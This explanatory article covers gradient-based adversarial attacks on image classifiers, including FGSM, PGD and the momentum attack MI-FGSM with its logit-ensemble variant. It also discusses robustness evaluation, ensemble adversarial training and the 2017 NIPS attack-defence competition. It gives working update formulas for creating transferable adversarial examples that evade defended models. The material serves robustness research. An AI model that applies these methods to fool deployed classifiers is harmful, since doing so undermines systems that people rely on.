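# Momentum and Decoupled Direction–Norm Attacks, and Why Robustness Tests Depend on the Strength of the Attack

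## How attacks are used to measure a classifier's robustness

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Image classifiers are the most studied case. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the problem in deep neural networks in 2013, although researchers had attacked spam filters before deep learning became dominant (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). A well-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is a picture of a panda that the classifier GoogLeNet labels correctly. When every pixel value is shifted by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the network labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence, even though the two pictures look the same to a person.

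Researchers usually test a proposed defence by attacking it. They search for adversarial examples and count the test images that the classifier still gets right. That count depends on both the classifier and how well the search works, and the main difficulty in measuring robustness is separating these two effects.

An image is a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so x has 3,072 numbers. The true class is y. The classifier computes a list z of raw scores, called logits, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length as x, and the classifier receives x + δ.

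Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. The limit is usually on an ℓp norm, which measures the perturbation's size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ones. The ℓ0 norm is the number of changed values, though for colour images the paper's count includes a pixel only once however many of its channels change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. A fourth, ℓ1, is the sum of the absolute changes. The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms all equal 1. If all 3,072 values shift by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, the ℓ∞ norm is only 0.031 but the ℓ2 norm is 1.74.

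An attack's budget, ε, is the largest norm its perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets it at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, small enough that the correct label should not change for any image within the budget. Such limits are a crude stand-in for whether two images look the same to a person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that real attackers rarely face them, but argues that a model that fails within a small ℓp budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

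The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's architecture, weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend this assumption because, as in cryptography, a defence should not depend on keeping its algorithm secret. A transfer attack does not need the target's gradients. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a different model, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This often works even when the two models differ in architecture and training data.

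### Two ways to pose the search

The attacker can fix the size of the perturbation and look for the worst error, or fix the error and look for the smallest perturbation. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, put the two problems next to each other; in the present notation they are:

| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
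|---|---|---|
| Search | maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ | minimise ‖δ‖p over δ |
| Subject to | ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 | predicted class of x + δ ≠ y, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 |
| Result for one image | an error inside the budget, or none found | a distance to the nearest error found |

Here L is a loss, a number that rises as the classifier does worse on the true class. Both versions are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong class chosen in advance.

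Rony and colleagues regard the fixed-budget problem as easier than the minimum-norm problem. Its constraints apply only to δ, so a simple formula can bring δ back within bounds whenever a step takes it outside them. The minimum-norm problem has a constraint on the classifier's prediction, and no such formula exists for that constraint. However, a minimum-norm attack looks for the distance to each image's nearest error, and that distance determines whether the image counts as broken at any budget. If the distance is 0.3 for one image and 0.6 for another, then at a budget of 0.5 the first counts as broken and the second does not. One run therefore produces a whole robustness curve, a plot of accuracy against ε, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new search at each value of ε.

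### What the attack maximises

The most common loss is cross-entropy, which is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y of the true class:

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The logit-difference loss, which Carlini and Wagner made popular and which often carries their initials (CW), skips the probabilities:

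LD(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y

The margin loss subtracts the true class's score from the highest score among the wrong classes, so it is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Cross-entropy has no threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones in this way. For example, suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. Logits of 3.9, 4.1 and 1 give a wrong answer with a cross-entropy of 0.82, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a right answer with a higher cross-entropy, 0.92. An attack can therefore raise cross-entropy without bringing the classifier closer to a mistake.

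Very confident classifiers cause a second problem, because the gradient of cross-entropy is a sum of terms weighted by 1 − p_y and by the probabilities of the wrong classes, all of which approach zero as p_y approaches 1. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a p_y of 0.87. Multiplying them by ten changes no prediction, but p_y then differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion, and the gradient nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its computed gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work far better. Using the logit difference as the loss avoids the vanishing weights, though Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle cause problems for it too.

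The choice of loss also affects minimum-norm attacks. Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), with target classes picked at random. The attacks always succeeded with both losses, but the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbations was 3.47 with a logit-difference objective and 4.35 with cross-entropy.

### From one gradient step to many

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L(x, y), is a list of numbers that give the rate at which the loss changes as each input value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses it once:

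x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the entry is 0). If the loss is approximately linear near x, a perturbation δ raises it by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the i-th gradient entry. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anywhere from −ε to ε, so each term is largest when δᵢ is ε with the sign of gᵢ. Even a value with a tiny gradient should move the full distance, because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With 3,072 entries of average absolute size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the loss rises by about 0.96, a sizeable increase from changes that nobody would notice. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step for the linear approximation is the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm and multiplied by ε, which keeps the relative sizes of the entries.

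For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within its max-norm limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. Deep networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so a single long step can fail to find an adversarial example that exists within the limit.

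Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the long step with many short ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM), which other authors call I-FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

with a fresh gradient at each new point. The step size α says how far each value moves per step, and the clipping returns any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range. On the 0–255 scale with ε = 8, a value that began at 100 and has reached 110 goes back to 108, and one that began at 253 can rise no further than 255. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level and, for ε = 8, ten of them. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe an alternative: set α = ε/T for T steps, so that the total movement cannot exceed the budget.

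Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a standard test, changes mainly the starting point:

x₀ = x + u, with u drawn at random from inside the budget

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞ this is the same clipping as before. For ℓ2 it shrinks a perturbation that is too long until its length equals ε and leaves its direction alone. Carlini and colleagues call BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start, and they advise against counting the two as separate tests. (Despite its name, PGD as an attack climbs the loss.)

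The random start matters because the loss has many local maxima inside the budget, and a search that always starts from x always ends at the same one. Running the attack from several starts reaches several maxima, and the attacker keeps whichever run succeeds. On an MNIST model, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy after 100 steps from a single start and 89.3% with 20 starts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

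The step size is harder to choose. With a budget of eight brightness levels and 20 steps, steps of 0.1 levels add up to only two levels, so the search never gets near the edge of the budget. Steps of 16 levels send every value straight to one edge or the other, so the search never tries anything in between. Mądry and colleagues used steps of two levels. Croce and Hein found that results depend heavily on the step size and that the loss levels off after a few iterations at most fixed step sizes, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how thorough an attack was.

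Attacks also supply training data. Mądry and colleagues formulate adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the classifier's weights θ are chosen to minimise the average, over training images, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, so for each batch the training program runs PGD against the current weights (seven steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments) and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on clean and FGSM images with equal weight, which cut an MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets training on FGSM examples gave no protection against PGD, because the network had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that one-step attacks produce.

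### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

A classifier's true robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is rarely possible because, as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly.

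If an attack succeeds on an image, the classifier is not robust there, and anyone can check this by measuring the perturbation and confirming that the classifier mislabels the perturbed image. If the attack fails, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed an adversarial example because of too few steps, a bad step size or a vanishing gradient. Another possible cause is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Because an attack can miss vulnerable images, the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

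Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of test images correctly with no attack, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Their accuracy averages 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard combination of four attacks. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Both AutoAttack figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could lower them.

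Certified methods prove, for some images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound. The gap between the two is often wide, but for one MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, the proofs cover 93.32% of images and the model classifies 93.96% correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures.

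### Several attacks on the same images

Each successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, so successes from different attacks can be combined. For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels ten unaltered test images. If attack A fools it on images 1 to 4 and attack B on images 3 to 6, the two attacks together fool it on six of the ten.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
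|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 60% |
| Either attack | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | 40% |

Reporting the lower of the two accuracies gives 60%. Counting an image as broken when either attack succeeds gives 40%, because the classifier fails on six of the ten images. If both attacks had broken the same four images, the combined accuracy would have stayed at 60%, and if they had broken no images in common, it would have fallen to 20%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image before averaging. Near-copies of one attack add little because they break mostly the same images, while attacks that work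 on different principles can add a lot.

One CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested classified 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22% of images correctly under four attacks run separately, but it classified only 29.35% correctly under all four. Measuring this image-by-image worst case also saves computation, since each later attack needs to run only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones.

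### Two meanings of a strong attack

Papers on attacks use the word "strong" in two senses. In the white-box setting, a stronger attack breaks more images on the model whose gradients it uses, so the measured robust accuracy is lower. In the transfer setting, a stronger attack produces examples that more often fool a model it has never used.

An attack can become stronger against the network used to compute its examples but weaker against other networks. Dong and colleagues computed examples on Inception v3, a network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection. Against Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and I-FGSM on 100%. When they tried the same examples on a related network, Inception v4, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% and I-FGSM on 22.8%. They attribute the reversal to overfitting, because I-FGSM's repeated steps settle into a maximum specific to Inception v3.

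The reversal does not always occur. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples computed on an independently trained copy, and PGD transferred slightly better than FGSM, reducing accuracy to 64.2% compared with 67.0% for FGSM.

A transferred example that fools the classifier proves an error, so transfer attacks also give upper bounds on robust accuracy. These bounds are usually looser than those from white-box attacks. For that network, the transfer attack gave 64.2%, while PGD with direct access to the gradients gave 45.8%. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when transferred examples succeed on images where the white-box attack failed. An attacker who can read the weights could also run the transfer attack, so the white-box search must have gone wrong, and gradient masking is a likely cause.

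## The momentum attack that won the 2017 NIPS competition

I-FGSM almost always fools the network whose gradients it uses, but its examples often fool other networks less reliably than examples from the one-step FGSM. Dong and colleagues designed the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) to keep the white-box strength of many steps while producing examples that also fool other networks. Each step follows a running sum of all the gradients so far, whereas I-FGSM follows only the latest one. Boris Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 to speed up optimisation methods, and it is now routine in training neural networks. The usual analogy is a heavy ball rolling downhill fast enough to pass through small dips that would trap a light one.

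### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. The step size is α = ε/T, the running sum g₀ starts at zero, and x₀ is the original image. Each step takes the gradient at the current image and makes two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line divides the new gradient by its ℓ1 norm and adds it to the running sum. Dong and colleagues normalise because the size of the gradient varies a lot between steps, and they note that any other norm would also work. Without normalisation, the tiny cross-entropy gradients from early steps, when the network is still confident, would contribute almost nothing to the sum compared with later ones.

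The second line moves every value by α in the direction of the sign of its accumulated gradient. With α = ε/T, the T steps move each value by at most ε, so the attack never has to project back into its ℓ∞ budget.

The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. At μ = 0 the sum holds only the newest gradient, and the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 1 the sum weights all the normalised gradients equally. In the last of ten steps, the first gradient has 1/512 the weight of the newest if μ is 0.5, and 512 times the weight if μ is 2.

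A two-pixel image shows the effect. Take μ = 1 and a step of 1.6 brightness levels, which is what ε = 16 and T = 10 give. Suppose that both attacks meet the same three normalised gradients. (In a real run the third would differ, because the two images have separated by then.)

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running sum | I-FGSM moves by | MI-FGSM moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
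| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.5, 0.3) | (+1.6, −1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.3) | (2.2, 0.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) | (+1.6, +1.6) |
| Total | | | (+4.8, +1.6) | (+4.8, +4.8) |

At step 2 the second pixel's gradient turns slightly negative. I-FGSM reverses by a full step because the sign function discards the entry's magnitude, and the pixel's net change is 1.6. In MI-FGSM the earlier 0.4 outweighs the −0.1, so the pixel keeps moving in the same direction and ends at 4.8. Any μ above 0.25 would have prevented the reversal. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ norm of 4.8, but the ℓ2 norm is 5.1 for I-FGSM and 6.8 for MI-FGSM.

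For an ℓ2 budget, the second update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · gₜ₊₁ / ‖gₜ₊₁‖₂

so each step has length α and keeps the relative sizes of the accumulated entries. For a targeted attack, the loss uses the class y* that the attacker wants in place of the true class, and the update subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss on y*.

### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on seven ImageNet classifiers. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three, here Inc-v3-ens3, Inc-v3-ens4 and IncRes-v2-ens, had gone through ensemble adversarial training, a defence aimed at transferred examples. The test images were 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that all seven networks classified correctly, so every error came from the attack. The budget was 16 brightness levels out of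 255, both iterative attacks took ten steps, and μ was 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the untargeted attacks succeeded on these percentages of images:

| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inc-v3-ens3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
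| Inc-v3-ens4 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

Against Inception v4, adding momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate and beat FGSM's by 20 points. MI-FGSM also transferred best to every other network from each of the other three surrogates. I-FGSM sometimes transferred better than FGSM. With Inception v4 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 35.8% of images and FGSM on 32.7%. The momentum attack also had the highest success rate in every transfer test with an ℓ2 budget. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, for example, the one-step attack fooled Inception v4 on 41.0% of images, the iterative attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%.

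Momentum improved only transfer. In the white-box setting, I-FGSM had success rates of 100.0%, 99.9%, 99.6% and 98.6% on the four ordinary networks, and MI-FGSM had 100.0%, 99.9%, 99.5% and 98.5%. I-FGSM already succeeded almost every time, so the experiment cannot show whether momentum helps a white-box search. A fair test needs networks that I-FGSM often fails to fool, and Croce and Hein later ran such white-box tests in their work on AutoAttack.

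Dong and colleagues then varied the settings one at a time. As they raised μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, the transfer rate rose to a single peak near 1.0 and then fell. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the test with a different surrogate, VGG-16, and found the best values at 1.0 and 1.2. Dong and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget from 1 to 40 levels in one-level steps. Transfer to ResNet-152 rose roughly in proportion to the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM, so an attacker using momentum can reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation.

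The number of steps had the largest effect on the comparison. Between one and ten steps, I-FGSM's transfer rate fell steadily while MI-FGSM's stayed high. The contrast was less sharp in later tests. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target. I-FGSM's success rate fell from 37.1% at two steps to 15.5% at twenty, and MI-FGSM's also fell as the number of steps increased. They attribute the decline to the sign function. Since sign(g) equals g/|g|, a sign step is an ordinary gradient step whose size is α/|g| for each pixel, which grows as the gradient shrinks. The attack therefore keeps overshooting near a maximum, where its steps should get shorter. Momentum smooths the direction but does not fix this problem. Tao and colleagues propose steps that can only shrink, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation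 with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes another fix for the same failure to converge.

Because I-FGSM does best with few steps, comparing the attacks at ten steps favours MI-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues computed examples for 10,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and averaged the success rates over a mix of convolutional and transformer networks. At the usual ten steps, I-FGSM reached 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6%. With each attack at its own best setting, they reached 51.6% and 56.7%, which reduced MI-FGSM's lead from 19.5 points to 5.1. Much of the benefit of momentum is therefore that MI-FGSM still works well at a step count that weakens I-FGSM.

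### Attacking several networks at once

An example that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one. Dong and colleagues therefore merged the surrogates into a single classifier by averaging their logits,

z(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + w_K z_K(x), with weights that sum to 1,

and ran MI-FGSM on the cross-entropy of the merged logits. They compared this with averaging the networks' probabilities and with averaging their losses.

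The gradient formula suggests why it matters whether the attack averages the networks' losses or their logits. Suppose there are two classes and two networks, one very confident in the true class (logits 10 and 0) and one less so (1 and 0). If the attack averages the losses, each network's gradient is multiplied by its own 1 − p_y, which is about 0.00005 for the confident network and 0.27 for the other. The less confident network gets nearly 6,000 times the weight, so the network that is harder to fool has little effect on the attack. If the attack averages the logits, the combined logits are 5.5 and 0, and both networks' gradients are multiplied by the same factor, 0.004. This factor is small, but dividing by the ℓ1 norm removes it. Dong and colleagues give a looser reason, that logits capture finer detail of each network's output than probabilities do.

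Each test held out one of the four ordinary networks as the target and attacked the other three together. With Inception v3 held out, MI-FGSM fooled it on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Averaging logits gave the best transfer for all three attacks and all four held-out networks.

Combining surrogates raised the success rate about as much as adding momentum did. With the best single surrogate, I-FGSM had a 37.8% success rate on Inception v3, and MI-FGSM reached 69.8% with the same surrogate. I-FGSM with three surrogates reached 72.1%. Dong and colleagues compare the procedure to training a model, with the surrogates as the training data, the adversarial example as what is fitted, and transfer as generalisation. Generalisation also tends to improve with more data and with momentum.

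### Networks defended against transferred examples

The three defended networks came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which started from a flaw in adversarial training with one-step examples. A network can lower its loss on such examples by becoming robust, or by bending its loss surface near each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction, which is a form of gradient masking.

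A defended Inception v3 network from earlier work appeared strongly robust, misclassifying 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of one-step examples made from its own gradients. One-step examples made from Inception v4, an undefended network, raised the defended network's error to 36.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then took a small random step before computing the defended network's gradient, to move away from the sharply curved part of the loss surface, and its error on these white-box examples reached 64.8%.

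Ensemble adversarial training computes some of the adversarial examples on other networks, whose weights stay fixed. The network in training cannot influence those networks' gradients, so it cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own loss. Half of each training batch consists of one-step adversarial examples, generated in rotation by the network in training and the fixed ones. Inc-v3-ens3 is an Inception v3 network trained with two fixed networks, an Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. Inc-v3-ens4 adds an Inception-ResNet v2 as a third fixed network. IncRes-v2-ens is an Inception-ResNet v2 trained with a fixed Inception v3 and another, fixed Inception-ResNet v2.

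Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with adversarial examples made on other networks that had played no part in training. The highest error over a series of attacks was 44.4% for an undefended Inception-ResNet v2, 34.5% after ordinary one-step adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training, against 20.2% on clean images. In the white-box setting, iterative attacks still broke the ensemble-trained networks about as easily as the earlier defended network. Tramèr and colleagues argued that iterative attacks matter to a black-box attacker only if the examples transfer, and the strongest transferred attacks in their tests were versions of FGSM.

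MI-FGSM weakens that argument, because it is an iterative attack whose examples do transfer. A single surrogate was not enough, with under 16% success on IncRes-v2-ens in every case. So Dong and colleagues held out one defended network at a time and attacked the other six networks together, with averaged logits and 20 steps:

| Held-out defended network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
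| Inc-v3-ens3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | 37.6 |
| Inc-v3-ens4 | 15.0 | 18.7 | 40.3 |
| IncRes-v2-ens | 6.4 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

These networks had been among the most robust ImageNet models available, and momentum about doubled the rate at which adversarial examples fooled them. However, the attacker had an advantage. When Inc-v3-ens4 was the target, the surrogates included Inc-v3-ens3, which has the same architecture and was trained partly on adversarial examples made on the same kinds of network. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence would not have such a similar surrogate.

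Targeted attacks transferred far less, even with the budget tripled to 48 levels. Using six surrogates again, MI-FGSM made the held-out ordinary networks output the chosen class on 11.4% to 17.6% of images, compared with 3.3% to 9.0% for I-FGSM. Neither attack reached 1% on the defended networks.

### The competition

Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) is the organisers' account of it. They held the contest because a researcher who tests a new defence alone may not try the attack that breaks it, while independent teams have an incentive to find that attack.

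The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Each team submitted a program, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. An attack program received images but had no access to the defences it would face. The final round used 5,000 secret images, newly collected so that no team could have tuned its program on them. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew the budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels and gave it to the attack program. They then projected each output back into the budget so that no team could gain by exceeding it. Each batch had to finish within 500 seconds.

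An attack scored one point for each image on which it fooled a defence, and a defence scored one point for each adversarial image that it classified correctly. The organisers scaled the totals to between 0 and 1. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

Dong and colleagues' team, TsAIL from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 on a weighted average of the logits of eight networks. These were four ordinary networks, the three ensemble-trained ones, and an Inception v3 with ordinary adversarial training, which had a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

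The targeted entry used a different update from the one in the team's paper. It divided each gradient by its standard deviation instead of its ℓ1 norm, and replaced the sign function by rounding the accumulated gradient to a whole number between −2 and 2. Each pixel could therefore stay unchanged or change by one or two steps. The team had seen no transfer in targeted attacks, so it aimed this entry at a few widely used public networks. The entry scored 0.402, ahead of 0.369 for the second-placed team and 0.200 for the best baseline.

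In the untargeted track the leading entries were much closer. After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also worked out each attack's success rate against the one defence that resisted it best:

| Untargeted entry | Score | Against its most resistant defence |
|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 0.782 | 0.136 |
| Sangxia Huang | 0.777 | 0.341 |
| Stanford & Sun | 0.774 | 0.272 |
| iwiwi | 0.769 | 0.135 |
| FGSM baseline | 0.346 | 0.017 |

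TsAIL beat Huang's second-place entry by 2,514 successes out of 525,000. According to the organisers' report, Huang's update has no momentum. It takes sign steps on the averaged gradient of several networks, computes those gradients on randomly distorted copies of the image, and uses step sizes that Huang tuned by trial and error. In Huang's own tests it fooled the held-out Inc-v3-ens3 on 62.8% of images and Inc-v3-ens4 on 58.1%, compared with 37.6% and 40.3% for the momentum attack, though the images and surrogates were different. TsAIL's win shows that its whole entry was strong, but it gives little evidence about momentum itself, because an entry without momentum came within half a point on average and did much better against its hardest opponent.

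The competition was also less of a black-box test in practice than under its rules. IncRes-v2-ens had come first among 70 submissions in the first development round, and Tramèr and colleagues then published it. Most of the top defences in the final built on that network, and both leading attacks used it as one of their surrogates. In many pairings of attack and defence, the attacker therefore had the gradients of the defence's main component and lacked only the processing the defending team had added around it.

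The defence results depend heavily on how scores are combined across attacks. TsAIL's winning defence, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), uses a second network to remove perturbations before classification. The team trained this network on examples from 14 kinds of attack. The defence classified 95.3% of images correctly on average across all the attacks, but only 11.8% under the most damaging one. Rafael Moraes's entry, which placed 24th, had the best worst-case score, 53.6%. It perturbed images at random before passing them to IncRes-v2-ens. These worst-case scores may still overstate robustness, because accuracy could be lower if the worst attack were chosen separately for each image.

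### Why momentum examples transfer

Dong and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries, but that each also has small regions of error that few others share. They suggest that I-FGSM overfits by settling in these regions, and that momentum carries the search past them. As evidence, they report that the cosine similarity between successive updates, averaged over 1,000 images, was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. Cosine similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

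That measurement confirms that momentum steadies the search, but this is nearly true by construction. With μ = 1, the running sum at step 10 shares nine of its ten terms with the sum at step 9. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, successive moves have a cosine similarity of 0 for I-FGSM and 1 for MI-FGSM. The measurement is not evidence that steadiness lets the search escape from points where it would otherwise get stuck. The white-box results don't show I-FGSM getting stuck either, because its final points almost always fooled the surrogate and only transferred poorly to other networks.

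Dong and colleagues briefly offer a second explanation: steadier updates give the perturbation a larger ℓ2 norm, which may itself help transfer. A pixel that moves ε/T in the same direction T times ends up ε from its starting value, while a pixel that reverses ends up closer. If each step's sign were random, the typical distance would be ε/√T. With ε = 16, that is 11.3 levels after two steps, 5.1 after ten and 3.6 after twenty, so I-FGSM's declining transfer with more steps might also be due to smaller perturbations. The sign function adds to the difference in size because it gives a full step to accumulated gradients that are still small. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) finds many such values in the first three of ten steps and therefore replaces the sign with a smoother function.

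Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, tested the size explanation directly. They measured the ℓ2 norm as a root mean square, the typical change per value, which can be at most 16 under an ℓ∞ budget of 16. It was typically about 7 for PGD perturbations and about 12 for momentum ones, roughly 70% larger. They then ran seven optimisers on four surrogates and measured the average error of nine other networks.

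When they stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate, plain momentum produced smaller perturbations than plain gradient ascent, and its examples transferred less well. Adding a loss term that rewarded larger perturbations improved transfer in every case. When they tuned all the attacks to produce perturbations with a root mean square of 15, almost all of them transferred about equally well, regardless of optimiser. This is strong evidence that much of momentum's gain comes from using more of the perturbation budget. However, they found this equality at a single size close to the maximum, and a test at 7 or 12 might have shown differences between the methods.

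The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size, so size alone cannot explain MI-FGSM's success. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 levels, so its perturbations have about the largest ℓ2 norm that the ℓ∞ budget allows. Yet in Dong and colleagues' results, FGSM's examples fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of images and MI-FGSM's fooled it on 48.8%. A single gradient poorly predicts where the loss is high 16 levels away, and several gradients computed along the way predict it better. MI-FGSM's perturbations are larger than I-FGSM's and have a better direction than FGSM's.

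The experiments with an ℓ2 budget do not settle the matter, even though they limit the ℓ2 norm itself. Each step has length ε/T, so the steps sum to the full ε only if they all point the same way. Changes of direction shorten the total, so the final perturbation of the iterative attack without momentum can be shorter than the momentum attack's under the same budget. A cleaner comparison would rescale every perturbation to the same ℓ2 norm before trying it on other networks. For ℓ∞ tests, Chen and colleagues similarly ask researchers to keep the ℓ2 norm equal between attacks and report it alongside the budget.

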